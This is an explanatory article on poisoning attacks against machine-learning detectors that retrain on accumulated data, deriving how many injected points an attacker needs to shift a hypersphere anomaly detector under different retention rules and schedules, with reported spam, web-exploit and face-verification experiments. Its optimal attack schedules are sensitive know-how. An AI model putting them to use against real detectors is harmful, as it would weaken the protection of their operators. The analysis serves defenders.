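# Retraining on accumulated data and its exposure to poisoning

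## How models are retrained on the data they have accepted

Retraining on accumulated data means rebuilding a machine-learning model at intervals from a store of past examples that grows with use. Spam filters, virus scanners and network intrusion detectors commonly work this way because the mail, files and traffic they classify keep changing. Anyone who can send a message to a spam filter can supply some of the data used to train its next version. This exposes the filter to poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants.

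The harm from poisoning depends a good deal on what happens to old data. If the operator keeps everything, a poisoned point stays in the training set permanently, and one small shift in the model can make another possible. But a large store of old data also means that shifting a simple model takes a great many new points, whether they come from an attacker or reflect real change in the world.

### Why operators retrain

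A detector gets worse if nobody updates it, because of drift, which is genuine change over time in the data it has to handle. In security, some of that change is deliberate. *Trident* (2026) reports that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services, read the verdicts and rewrite the code until no scanner flags it. A classifier trained on older malware then has to classify files that no longer resemble its training examples. The usual remedy is for experts to periodically label new samples, add them to the training set and retrain the model.

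*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse a malware detector performs when it is not retrained. The team took 1.5 million Windows program files from 2017 and 2018, trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on the first month, and tested it on each later month with the alarm threshold set to flag 1% of harmless files. Without retraining, the model caught 56.6% of the malware on average. With monthly retraining on all the data, correctly labelled, it caught 86.7%. The F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 66.3 to 91.4 out of 100. Some of that gap is probably due to the two years' files coming from separate releases with different sampling. On Android apps, the same kind of model had a smaller but still substantial gain, from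 78.1 to 86.1.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a company retrains its malware detector every month. During the month, it collects new files without yet knowing which are malicious. It then decides which files to add to its training data and how to label them. Analysts may inspect some, and the company may rely on the current model's predictions for the rest. The company adds the accepted files to those from earlier months and may remove some stored files, such as old ones. It then retrains the model on the remaining files and deploys the new version, which classifies the next month's files.

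In symbols, if Sₜ is the store in month t, Aₜ the newly admitted data and Oₜ the data dropped, then

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + Aₜ − Oₜ

and the next model, fₜ₊₁, is the result of fitting to Sₜ₊₁. There is a loop here that the formula does not show. Where the verdicts of the current model fₜ help to determine Aₜ, the mistakes of one version become training data for the next. An operator who throws away all old data every month does not fully escape this. As Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out, the last model usually selects or labels some of the data for its successor, so even then the past leaks through.

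### The hypersphere detector and bootstrap retraining

Much of the theory concerns a very simple model with this loop in it, the hypersphere detector. It is an anomaly detector, meaning that it learns only what normal data look like and flags whatever does not fit. Each email or network connection becomes a point x, a list of numbers. The centre of the model is the mean of the n training points,

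c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

and the detector classifies a new point as normal if it lies within a fixed radius R of that centre, that is, if ‖x − c‖ ≤ R. Everything further out is an anomaly. (A hypersphere is just a sphere in however many dimensions the data have.)

In bootstrap retraining, a new point joins the training set only if the current model classifies it as normal; the operator discards the rest. Retraining on the accepted points then moves the model's centre. The name comes from Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, who wrote in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) that such a classifier "bootstraps itself", and is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique called the bootstrap. They chose the rule to be conservative. It admits only points within R of the current centre, so a single distant point cannot drag the mean arbitrarily far. But the rule checks only where a point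 lies, so it also accepts a hostile point just inside the sphere.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) makes two further assumptions. The first is that the radius never changes in the version it analyses, on the grounds that operators usually set the radius by hand after looking at the alarms, and that a self-adjusting radius could also be poisoned. The second is that the initial centre and radius come from purely innocuous data. The later guarantees depend on this second assumption, and a real operator has to make sure it holds.

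Barreno and colleagues chose this detector because it allows an exact analysis; nobody proposed it as the best available. Kloft and Laskov list uses in intrusion detection, wireless sensor networks and the monitoring of jet-engine vibration. With a kernel function, which measures distances as if in a transformed space, a sphere in that space can represent a quite irregular region of the original data. Still, theorems about the sphere concern a mean, and how far they apply to other models is a separate question.

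### Admission, retention and schedule

The phrase "retraining policy" tends to run together three decisions that an operator can take separately.

The admission rule determines which new points may enter the store, and with what labels. Bootstrap retraining is one such rule, and paying analysts to label every file is another. The choice matters even when there is no attacker. Minnei and colleagues tried letting the model label new files itself wherever it was confident, with no human checks after the first month. On the Windows data the F1 score came out between 54.6 and 60.9, depending on the settings, which is worse than the 66.3 of the model they never retrained at all. The model's errors went back into its training data and bred more errors. When analysts instead labelled a well-chosen tenth of each month's files, the best selection methods reached about 90, close to full labelling. (Self-labelling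 of this kind admits points to both classes, whereas bootstrap retraining admits only normal ones, but the two share the feedback.)

The retention rule determines which stored points the learner keeps for the next retraining. A keep-all learner drops nothing. A windowed learner keeps a fixed number n of points and drops one for each it adds. Minnei and colleagues kept the full history because their data were manageable in size, but they noted that a window would keep retraining practical in a long deployment and would stop old samples from dominating the training set by sheer number.

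The schedule determines when to refit. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, isolated this choice rather neatly. They sorted 23,190 Android malware samples from five families by date, cut them into batches of 50, and trained classifiers to tell one family from another under three regimes: never retraining, retraining at every batch, and retraining only when a statistical test signalled that the data had changed. The triggered schedule gave accuracy comparable to constant retraining with far fewer refits. In all three regimes each model saw only one batch of the changing family, so retention stayed the same while the schedule varied. (The accuracies themselves are optimistic, because the researchers tuned each model on its own test data; they did so under every regime, which makes the comparison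 fairer than the levels.)

Distinguishing the retraining schedule, the admission rule and the retention rule prevents some bad inferences. A system that is retrained nightly may or may not still store last year's data. A system that trains only on data the model accepts may keep those data for a week or forever. The early analyses of the hypersphere detector combined bootstrap admission with keeping all admitted data. Kloft and Laskov later combined the same admission rule with a retention window and reached a very different conclusion about security.

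### Where the question came from

The question grew out of an email-virus detector built at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-2000s. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), a dissertation by one of its designers, describes the project. Anti-virus companies at the time wrote signatures by hand, which left machines exposed for hours or days while a new virus spread. The Berkeley group instead monitored outgoing mail, assuming that an infected computer behaves very differently from its owner. An anomaly detector picked out suspicious messages, a second classifier compared each of them with that user's habits and with known viruses, and a final stage quarantined a machine if too many of its last ten messages looked viral.

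In tests with six viruses of the day, each treated as new, the two-stage system classified about 99% of messages correctly. The anomaly detector alone had flagged between 16% and 19% of normal mail. But the people who wrote these viruses did not know about the system, and Nelson concedes that the group could not tell how well a virus designed to evade it would do. He also acknowledges that "we never considered that our training data may be contaminated by malicious data."

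Nelson's 2005 master's thesis addressed that omission. He replaced the actual detector, a one-class support vector machine, with the hypersphere because it was easier to analyse. He hoped to extend the results afterwards, but by 2010 nobody had pursued this. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) also traces the topic to the design of virus and intrusion detectors.

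### What the attacker can do, and wants

Whether a model is secure depends on what the attacker can do and knows. The standard attacker in this line of work can add data but cannot edit what is already stored. In Kloft and Laskov's version, the attacker can watch the traffic going to a server and send their own, but has no write access to the machine. The attacker also knows the learning algorithm, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker knows the current model exactly, arguing that anyone who can eavesdrop on the same traffic can train a near copy.

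Nelson's original analysis makes an even harsher assumption, that every new training point comes from the attacker once the attack begins. He calls this unrealistic. The assumption is still useful because a defence that survives such an attacker also survives weaker ones, but it can make a tolerable system look hopeless.

In some systems, poisoning is better described as modifying existing data points than as adding new ones. The US standards agency NIST (2025) includes both in its definition of data poisoning, which is control over a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Huang and colleagues give the example of a detector that monitors traffic volumes on a backbone network. Each data point is a slice of time, so an attacker cannot insert a new point but can add some traffic to many existing ones.

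Integrity attacks, one of the two main types, aim to get something harmful accepted. Against the hypersphere detector, the attacker tries to move the centre until the sphere covers a target point outside it, such as a particular intrusion. For the backbone detector, Huang and colleagues report that an attacker who raised average traffic on the network's links by 10% during one week of training data could then get a denial-of-service attack past the detector 28% of the time, compared with 3.67% without poisoning.

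An availability attack makes a system reject normal data until the system is useless and its owner turns it off. Nelson showed this on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam. After the filter was trained to treat messages full of ordinary words as spam, it mistook legitimate mail for spam. With 10,000 messages in the initial training set, 101 attack messages were enough to make the filter unusable.

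The two aims can overlap in their effects. When a sphere of fixed radius moves towards an attacker's target, it also moves away from normal data on the far side and starts to reject them. An attacker who wants only to get one intrusion through may therefore reveal the attack by causing false alarms.

### Permanence and inertia

Under bootstrap retraining with keep-all retention, an attack point accepted in January is still part of the mean in December. Its weight shrinks as the store grows but never reaches zero. One retraining can move the centre by no more than one radius, however many points an attacker sends, because every admitted point lies within R of the old centre. But the moved sphere accepts some points that the old one would have rejected, so the attacker can place the next batch in the newly covered region. This lasting effect is why Huang and colleagues warn that careless retraining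 can amplify a weak attack over many rounds.

A learner that keeps all its data becomes harder to shift as the data accumulates. If its boundary is a sphere centered on the mean of the data, one accepted point can move the mean of 99 others by at most a hundredth of the sphere's radius, and the mean of 9,999 others by at most a ten-thousandth. Barreno and colleagues observe that the attacker's own points add to this resistance, so those placed early make later moves harder. Nelson found that the number of attack points needed grows exponentially with the distance the attacker wants to move the sphere, which he considered good news for the defender. He added that the same detector becomes less and less able to follow legitimate change.

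How well a large store of data protects a model from poisoning depends on how that data is spread across the model's parameters. SpamBayes had 10,000 stored messages, but they did little to limit the effect of 101 attack messages. Huang and colleagues explain that common words occur so often in stored mail that their scores barely move, but most words are rare and have almost no stored evidence behind them. A new message is unlikely to contain any particular rare word but quite likely to contain several, so an attacker who shifts the scores of enough rare words can get ordinary mail filtered as spam without changing the scores of common words. The sphere has a single centre, and every stored point counts equally towards its position, which is a large part of why the centre is so hard to move.

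## Calculating the cost of moving a model that keeps all its data

Because every stored point has the same weight in a mean, we can calculate how many points an attacker needs to move the hypersphere detector a given distance. Joseph and colleagues trace the first analysis to Nelson's master's thesis and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Anthony Joseph. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, gave an alternative proof that uses little more than algebra and a logarithm.

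The detector starts with N clean points, uses bootstrap retraining and never discards data. The attacker supplies all the new data and wants the detector to accept a particular target outside the sphere. The displacement D is the distance the centre has moved towards that target, measured in radii. A target two radii beyond the surface is three radii from the original centre, and the sphere reaches it when D = 2.

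### One point at a time

Take a store of m points with mean c, and suppose the operator retrains after every accepted point. Adding a point x changes the mean to

c′ = c + (x − c) / (m + 1).

The centre therefore moves towards x by a fraction 1/(m + 1) of the distance between them. The attacker wants x to be as far away as possible, but the detector rejects any point more than R from the centre. Only movement towards the target helps the attacker, so the best place for x is where the line from the centre to the target crosses the sphere of radius R around the centre. The problem may have hundreds of dimensions, but this reduces it to one.

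A point in that position moves the centre by 1/(m + 1) radii, which is about 1/m when the store is large. The attacker's first point joins N others, the next joins N + 1, and so on, so after i attack points the displacement is

D = 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + i).

Each term is slightly smaller than the area of a strip of width one under the curve 1/x. Putting the strips side by side gives the area from N to N + i, which is a logarithm:

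D ≤ ln(1 + i/N).

Turned round, this gives the attacker's minimum cost:

i ≥ N(e^D − 1).

With 1,000 clean points and a target that requires D = 2, the formula shows that the attacker needs at least 6,390 points. Adding up the actual fractions gives 6,393, so the bound is very close to the true number. The attacker's first point moves the centre by about a thousandth of a radius, and the last moves it about a seventh as far.

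The number of attack points needed grows exponentially with distance because moving the model each further radius requires the stored data to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. Starting from 1,000 stored points, an attacker needs roughly 1,700 points to move the model the first radius, another 4,700 for the second and another 12,700 for the third.

Kloft and Laskov show that an attacker gains nothing by accepting a smaller move now in exchange for a larger one later if the learner keeps all its data. The size of the next step depends only on how many points are stored, not on their positions, so the best strategy is to place each point where it moves the model most.

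### Several points per retraining

Most operators retrain on batches. All the points in a batch face the same version of the detector, so an attacker can put the entire batch on the surface of the current sphere but cannot exploit the shift that the batch will cause until the operator retrains.

Suppose the store grows from Mₜ₋₁ points to Mₜ at retraining t. The new batch makes up a fraction 1 − Mₜ₋₁/Mₜ of the enlarged store and sits one radius ahead of the old centre, so the centre moves forward by that fraction of a radius. Over T retrainings,

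D = T − (M₀/M₁ + M₁/M₂ + … + Mₜ₋₁/Mₜ + … + M_T₋₁/M_T),

where M₀ = N and M_T = N + M, with M the total number of attack points.

Every ratio in the brackets is above zero, so D is always less than T. Adding a million attack points at once to a store of 1,000 moves the centre by only 0.999 radii. With repeated batches, however, an attacker with enough points can move the centre any distance if retraining continues indefinitely.

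The attacker still has to decide how to divide the points among the batches, which Barreno and colleagues describe as balancing current gain against future gain.

If the store grows from 1,000 points to 4,000 over two retrainings, and holds K points after the first, the displacement is 2 − 1,000/K − K/4,000 radii. This is 0.96 radii for K = 1,500, exactly 1 for K = 2,000, and 0.92 for K = 3,000. The displacement is largest when the store grows by the same factor both times, which here means doubling at each retraining.

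The same holds for any number of retrainings. Multiplying all the ratios Mₜ₋₁/Mₜ together gives N/(N + M), whatever the attacker does in between, and positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The store should therefore grow geometrically, by a constant factor at each retraining. This is the solution that Nelson gives, and it leads to

M ≥ N[(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1], for D below T.

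(Nelson's dissertation prints D/R where this formula has D. The dissertation defines D as a number of radii, so dividing by R again is a slip.)

For N = 1,000, D = 2 and T = 4, the constant factor is exactly two:

| Retraining | Attack points added | Points in store | Displacement in radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 1.5 |
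| 4 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2.0 |

The attack takes 15,000 points, and more than half of them are used to move the centre the last half-radius. Other ways of adding the same 15,000 points fall short of the target. Four equal batches move the centre 1.77 radii, the attack's four batches in reverse order, largest first, move it 1.39, and a single batch moves it 0.94.

### The block-stacking comparison

Nelson arrived at the geometric rule by showing that the attacker's problem is equivalent to an old puzzle in mechanics, which asks how far a stack of blocks can reach beyond the edge of a table. Van Woerkom, in *Making a slanting tower stacking blocks*, explains that the upper of two blocks stays in place if its centre of mass is above the lower one, so it can stick out by at most half its length. In a taller stack, the same rule applies at every level to the combined centre of mass of all the blocks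 above. The stack reaches furthest when that centre is directly over the outer edge of the block below.

Let each block be 2R long, so that its centre is one radius in from its edge. Sliding a new block under the stack adds mass one radius inward from the current centre of mass, so the combined centre moves inward by R times the new block's share of the total mass. A batch of attack points moves the detector's centre in the same way. The top block corresponds to the first batch, the bottom block to the last, and a weight N on the outer tip of the top block to the initial data. The overhang, from that tip to the edge of the table, equals the total distance the detector's centre has moved.

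When the blocks weigh the same, each new block at the bottom adds less overhang than the last, because the stack above it is heavier. A builder who can choose the weights does better by making each lower block heavier, so that every block adds the same overhang. In the example, the blocks weigh 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, and each adds half a radius.

### How often to retrain

The attacker needs fewer points when there are more retrainings. A two-radius displacement is impossible with only two retrainings, but it takes 26,000 points over three, 15,000 over four, and about 8,300 over ten. As the operator retrains more often, the number approaches the one-at-a-time figure of about 6,400.

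Most of this reduction comes from the first few extra retrainings. Barreno and colleagues write that the required effort decreases exponentially with the number of iterations, but this fits only the steep early part of the curve. Once T is well above D, doubling the number of retrainings roughly halves the excess over the limit, from about 1,900 points at T = 10 to about 840 at T = 20.

Over one year, an attacker needs 15,000 poisoned points to move the model if the operator retrains quarterly, about 7,900 if monthly and about 6,400 if daily. Switching from quarterly to monthly retraining therefore removes about half the protection, while switching from monthly to daily removes less than a fifth of what is left. The number of poisoned points needed is also proportional to N, the number of clean points at the start, so an operator who wants monthly updates can make up for the loss by starting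 with 2,000 clean points instead of 1,000.

A slow schedule also protects only against an attacker who cannot wait. Three years of quarterly retraining provide the same twelve rounds as one year of monthly retraining, and the attacker's total falls to the same 7,900. Security is therefore a fairly weak reason to retrain this kind of model rarely, since detection can get much worse without updates, as it did in the malware tests by Minnei and colleagues.

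The geometric plan works only if the attacker can keep increasing the batch size. An attacker limited to 1,000 accepted points a month moves a detector that started with 1,000 points by half a radius in the first month, a third in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. The total shift reaches two radii after ten months, three after thirty, and four after eighty-two.

### Near and distant targets

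The protection the exponential gives depends heavily on where the target is. The table shows the minimum number of attack points for a store of 1,000 clean points.

| Displacement needed, in radii | 4 retrainings | 12 retrainings | Limit for very frequent retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 107 | 106 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 706 | 666 | 649 |
| 1 | 2,160 | 1,840 | 1,720 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 7,900 | 6,400 |
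| 3 | 255,000 | 30,600 | 19,100 |
| 5 | Impossible | 643,000 | 147,000 |

For a target just outside the sphere, e^D − 1 is almost equal to D, so the number of poisoned points needed is nearly proportional to the distance. Moving the model a tenth of a radius takes poisoned points equal to about a tenth of the store. The schedule also makes little difference in that range. An operator who relies on the exponential bound should know how far the intrusions of interest lie from the boundary, because an attacker with a choice of intrusions will presumably pick the nearest one that serves the purpose.

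Barreno and colleagues point out that a tighter sphere is harder to attack, because displacement is measured relative to the radius. If a target is three radii from the centre, halving the radius puts it six of the new radii away and raises the displacement needed from two to five. According to the last column of the table, the attacker then needs about 147,000 points instead of about 6,400. But a smaller sphere also excludes more of the normal data, so it raises more false alarms.

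### Starting without clean data

The main bound in the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues looks much weaker than these figures, because it describes a detector with no clean data behind it. All the training points come from the attacker. The first one has nothing to outweigh it and moves the centre by a full radius. From then on the attacker faces a store of one point, with T − 1 retrainings left and D − 1 radii to go. Putting those values into the batch formula and counting the first point in the total gives their result:

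M ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T − 1),

which approaches e^(D − 1) as the number of retrainings grows.

For D = 2 and T = 4, the formula gives 3.4, and four points are enough. The same displacement takes 15,000 points when the detector starts with 1,000 clean ones. A single attack point is enough for any target within one radius of the surface. Barreno and colleagues call this an apparent deficiency of their analysis and attribute it to the assumption that the adversary has complete control. They then give a stronger bound, N(e^D − 1), for a detector with N initial points.

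Comparing the two bounds shows that, in these examples, the exponential provides little protection unless it is multiplied by a large number of clean points. A detector that is newly installed, or just reset with a handful of examples, has very little protection. With ten clean points and frequent retraining, an attacker needs about 64 points to move the model by two radii. It therefore makes sense to collect and check a sizeable initial store before letting the detector train on data it has accepted itself.

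### How much depends on the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data, but on a working network some of it would be legitimate. Legitimate points add to the mass, and if normal behaviour has not changed, they also tend to pull the centre back towards its original position. The attacker then needs more points than the formula gives, and an attacker who supplies only a small, fixed share of the data cannot, under some conditions, reach the target with any number of points. But if normal traffic is drifting towards the target, it helps move the centre in that direction, and the bound on attack points no longer holds.

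The assumption of full control also means that no normal data arrive during the attack, so the analysis leaves out the false alarms that a moving sphere would cause. By the end of the four-round attack, the new sphere touches the old one at a single point, so the detector rejects nearly everything it used to accept.

The fixed radius matters more, because the result can fail completely without it. Suppose the operator resets the radius at each retraining to the distance between the mean and the farthest stored point, and one of the original points lies on the surface directly opposite the target. Each attack point then moves the centre towards the target and away from that original point, so the radius grows by the same distance and the next attack point can sit further out. When the operator retrains after each point, the radius is multiplied by (m + 2)/(m + 1) each time, and the product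 of these factors after i attack points is 1 + i/(N + 1). Both the radius and the position of the leading edge therefore grow linearly with the number of attack points. Reaching a target at three times the original radius now takes 1,001 points, compared with 6,393 when the radius is fixed.

The larger sphere also contains all of the original one, so it does not start rejecting old normal data and raising false alarms that would reveal the attack. Other rules for adjusting the radius would behave differently, and one that ignored the most distant few per cent of points would be harder to exploit at first. But an operator whose software sets its own threshold cannot assume that the exponential bound applies.

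The third assumption is that the model is a mean. Nelson takes the result as evidence that trimmed means, averages that leave out extreme values, are hard to poison as they accumulate data. Other models use their data less evenly. The one-class support vector machine in the original Berkeley virus detector draws its boundary from a subset of the training points, often those at the edge of the data, so parts of the boundary may be easy to move even when the training set is large. SpamBayes, similarly, bases its scores for rare words on few messages. For models like these, the relevant mass is the number of points that determine the part of the model under attack, which can be far smaller than the total number stored.

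Adding a kernel to the sphere makes less difference. The ideal attack point in the transformed space may not correspond to any real message or network request, so the attacker may be unable to send it. Kloft and Laskov report that an attacker can construct real inputs close enough to the ideal for the attack to succeed, though this increases the effort required by a moderate constant factor. The lower bound still holds, because being unable to use the best points can only increase the effort.

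### Correction and genuine change

Each point the attacker adds makes the centre harder to move, and because these points stay in the store after the attack, they make it just as hard to move the centre back. After the four-round attack, the store holds 16,000 points. Returning the centre to its starting place by adding new data would take at least 16,000 × (e² − 1), or about 102,000 points, even if each one lay in the best possible position and the operator retrained after every one. Ordinary traffic could not do this, because the displaced detector rejects nearly all of it before it can enter the training set. Deleting the 15,000 attack points would restore the old centre at once, if someone could identify them.

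The derivation does not depend on who sent the data or why, so a detector that nobody has attacked has the same difficulty adapting to legitimate change. If normal behaviour moves by two radii, a detector with 1,000 stored points needs at least 6,390 new ones to follow it, and one with 100,000 needs at least 639,000. The real numbers would be higher, because ordinary data scatter around their own average instead of lining up on the leading edge of the sphere.

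Kloft and Laskov (2012) are less pleased with the exponential bound than Nelson was. They call it "not quite useful" because a learner that memorises everything loses the ability to adjust, which was the reason for retraining it. Their objection is strong where the data change quickly, but where normal behaviour is stable, or moves only a small fraction of a radius over the detector's working life, keeping all the data does little harm and protects the detector. An operator who needs the detector to adapt has to discard some old data, and with a window of fixed size the number of points an attacker must inject grows only linearly with the displacement.

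## Choosing how long to keep old data

A detector can follow change only if new data eventually outweigh old data. Operators can arrange this in several ways, but many still keep all their data. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), operators usually update a malware detector either by training a new model on all the available data or by continuing to train the existing model on newly labelled samples. Continued training does not need the old files, but they still influence the model through its parameters. Neither method sets a date after which an old sample stops affecting the detector.

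### Four rules for dropping a point

Kloft and Laskov analysed the alternative, a windowed learner. When a new point x replaces a stored point x_old in a window of n points, the centre of the hypersphere detector moves to

c′ = c + (x − x_old) / n.

The divisor stays at n, whereas for a keep-all learner it grows with every accepted point. The operator still has to choose which point to drop, and Kloft and Laskov compare four rules:

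- Oldest-out drops the point that has been in the store longest.
- Random-out drops a point picked at random.
- Nearest-out drops the stored point closest to the new one.
- Average-out drops no actual point. It subtracts the current centre instead, so that c′ = c + (x − c) / n.

Average-out requires few resources because the learner has to store only the centre. Each update multiplies the weight of all earlier data by 1 − 1/n, so the weight of an old point shrinks but never reaches zero. With n = 1,000, a point retains about 37% of its original weight after 1,000 further updates and less than 1% after 5,000.

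### Why a window makes the attack linear

Suppose again that the attacker supplies all the new data. The best place for each attack point is still one radius ahead of the centre, in the direction of the target. Under average-out, x − c is then exactly one radius long, so the centre moves forward by 1/n radii. The next point does the same, as does every point after it. After i attack points the displacement is

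D = i/n,

and reaching a displacement D takes nD points.

Kloft and Laskov call this result "surprisingly pessimistic", since average-out differs from keep-all only in holding n fixed. With 1,000 stored points, the attacker needs another 1,000 points to move the center each additional radius. This number stays constant, whereas it grows under keep-all, because the attacker's early points lose their influence along with the clean ones.

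Random-out gives the same result on average, because the average position of a randomly chosen point is the centre. Individual attacks may progress a little faster or slower.

Kloft and Laskov give no separate formula for oldest-out. They describe it in their 2010 technical report as essentially equivalent to average-out, because in both cases what the learner drops does not depend on what the attacker does. The attacker's progress is linear in the long run under both rules, but the update formula implies that it is about twice as fast under oldest-out. Once attack points fill the window, each lies one radius ahead of where the centre was when that point arrived. The points are half a window old on average, so the centre is about one radius ahead of where it was half a window earlier. It therefore moves about two radii for every window of n points, compared with one under average-out.

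The first window is a little slower, at about 1.72 radii, if the clean points' ages are unrelated to their positions. Oldest-out, the rule most people would think of first, is still weaker than average-out against this attacker.

A slow retraining schedule also protects a windowed learner less than it protects a keep-all one. Under average-out, a batch of b attack points moves the centre by b/n radii, so the attacker needs the same number of points to move it a given distance whether the operator retrains daily or monthly, as long as no batch exceeds the window. The schedule still limits the attacker's speed, since one retraining cannot move the centre by more than one radius. Under oldest-out, infrequent retraining helps somewhat, because the centre moves one radius per n points instead of two if each batch replaces the whole window.

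### Dropping the nearest neighbour

Nearest-out looks more promising. A new point can replace only the stored point closest to it, so an attacker cannot easily push out clean data on the far side of the sphere, and the store keeps its variety. The attacker's gain from one point is the distance between that point and the one it replaces, divided by n. If the stored points lie close together, the gain is small.

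No simple formula describes a whole attack on this rule, so Kloft and Laskov simulated one. They drew 100 points from a Gaussian distribution, set the radius so that about one normal point in a thousand would fall outside, and picked a random direction for the attack. They added 500 attack points, each chosen to give the largest immediate gain. They averaged ten runs for each number of dimensions they tested, from 2 to 100.

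The displacement grew linearly in every case. Its speed rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of dimensions and levelled off once there were as many dimensions as stored points. With few dimensions, the displacement after 500 points was comparable to that of a keep-all learner, whose theoretical limit at that stage is ln 6, or about 1.8 radii. With many dimensions, nearest-out let the centre move further than average-out, under which 500 points move it five radii.

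A rough calculation in the appendix to their paper accounts for the pattern. Around each stored point is a cell, the region closer to it than to any other stored point. If n equal, ball-shaped cells fill a sphere of radius R in d dimensions, each has a radius of about

r ≈ R / n^(1/d).

For 100 points this gives 0.1 R in two dimensions, 0.56 R in eight and 0.95 R in a hundred. In two dimensions the points are close together, so each new one replaces a close neighbour. In a hundred dimensions the nearest neighbour is far away, so replacing it moves the centre nearly as much as average-out would. The calculation treats cells as balls, which real cells are not, and it slightly understates the speed in the highest dimensions, but it gets the trend right.

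Web traffic is an unfavourable case. Kloft and Laskov represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contains, which gives a space of nearly 17 million dimensions. Most of that space is empty, but they needed about 250 independent directions to capture 99% of the variation among 1,000 normal requests. They concluded that this was enough for an attack on nearest-out to approach the speed of an attack on average-out.

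Under nearest-out, if the sphere moves so far that a stored point's cell lies entirely outside it, no acceptable new point can replace that point. Kloft and Laskov call such points "immune". Immune clean points slow an attack down, and the simulated attacker had to avoid creating them. But a poisoned point at the edge of the store can also become immune once the attack is over, as can normal data that have gone out of date. An operator who chooses a window to get rid of old data therefore has no guarantee that nearest-out will remove it.

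### Near targets again

The table compares how many attack points an attacker needs when the store starts with 1,000 clean points and the operator retrains after each new point. The keep-all and average-out figures come from formulas that Kloft and Laskov prove, and the oldest-out figures come from applying the update rule repeatedly.

| Displacement needed, in radii | Oldest-out | Average-out | Keep-all |
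|---|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 57 | 58 | 60 |
| 0.179 | 165 | 179 | 196 |
| 1 | 694 | 1,000 | 1,720 |
| 3 | 1,670 | 3,000 | 19,100 |

For a displacement of three radii, an attack takes more than six times as much effort when all the data is kept as it does under average-out. For 0.179 radii, it takes less than a tenth more. When the displacement D, measured in radii, is small, the ratio between the two efforts is about 1 + D/2, so the advantage of keeping all the data disappears as the target approaches the boundary.

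The two small displacements in the table come from real attacks. Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany and generated attack traffic with 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing whether systems can be broken into. They fitted the sphere to 1,000 normal requests, setting the radius so that 0.1% of normal traffic would fall outside. The nearest exploit, an overflow attack on WebAdmin, lay 0.058 radii outside the boundary, and the farthest, an attack on Microsoft's web server, lay 0.179 radii outside. At such small distances, the exponential protection from keeping all old data would have made little difference.

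The defender may do better with other data. Kloft and Laskov scaled every request's vector to length one, and the entries are counts, which can't be negative, so no request can be more than √2 from the centre. The radius of a sphere that holds 99.9% of normal traffic is probably most of that distance, which leaves little room for an exploit to lie far outside. With other features, attacks might lie several radii away, and the bottom row of the table would apply.

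For near targets, the number of stored points matters far more than the rule for dropping them. Moving a keep-all store that has grown to 100,000 points by 0.179 radii takes about 19,600 attack points. The same shift takes 17,900 with an average-out window of 100,000 points, but only 179 with a window of 1,000. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a practical compromise, and for exploits like theirs it is almost as resistant as keeping everything. However, a large window also adapts more slowly to legitimate changes in the data than a small one, because the number of stored points limits those changes in the same way.

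### Attacking a small window of web traffic

Kloft and Laskov also ran the full attack on real requests. They used the nearest-out rule because, they wrote, "trivial methods" can defeat the other rules. For each of the 20 exploits, they trained the detector on 250 normal requests, then gave it only attack requests until it accepted the exploit as normal.

All 20 attacks succeeded. They needed attack requests equal to between 2% and 35% of the window, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. The attacks progressed at about half the speed that the average-out formula predicts, which Kloft and Laskov attribute to the approximations needed to turn ideal attack points into real requests. This slowdown offers little protection because the attacks still needed so few requests.

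The same attack was not run against a keep-all detector, but the plotted theoretical limit for that detector is almost a straight line over this range. Adding attack points equal to 35% of the store moves an average-out detector by 0.35 radii and a keep-all detector by at most 0.30.

The test's window of 250 requests was very short, equal to about 25 minutes of traffic on the institute's server, which received 145,069 requests in ten days. The attacker also controlled everything that arrived, which would be unusual on a busy site. The experiment mainly shows that real requests can produce the linear progress that the theory predicts.

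### Stored faces

Face recognition provides a separate test of the two policies, with much smaller stores. Some systems add new images of a user to the stored template to keep up with ageing or a new beard. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues built a simple verifier of this kind for *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012). Each user's template was the mean of ten images, and the system updated it with any new image close enough to that mean. The team photographed 40 people, had each one attack every other (1,560 pairs), and compared average-out with keep-all.

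With average-out, most attackers needed 10 to 20 images to replace the victim's template with their own. But the chance that the system would accept the attacker's real face as the victim's had already risen from about 1% to between 10% and 20% after five images, and it reached nearly 50% for most victims after ten. After five images, the system still recognised victims about as often as before, so they would have had little reason to suspect anything. After ten, it rejected them noticeably more often.

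When all the images were kept, a complete takeover required many more attack images, but the attacker's early gains remained significant, as the formulas predict. With ten initial images, five attack images move an average-out template by 0.5 radii of the update region and a keep-all template by 0.39. Moving the template two radii takes 20 attack images under average-out and about 64 under keep-all. When Biggio and colleagues started with five images instead of ten, the attacker needed half as many images under both policies, also as predicted.

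This experiment gives reason to doubt that a strict admission rule would solve the problem. Biggio and colleagues set the update threshold so conservatively that, without an attack, the system never updated most users' templates. It therefore failed to adapt to those users, yet an attacker who knew the threshold could still move a user's template.

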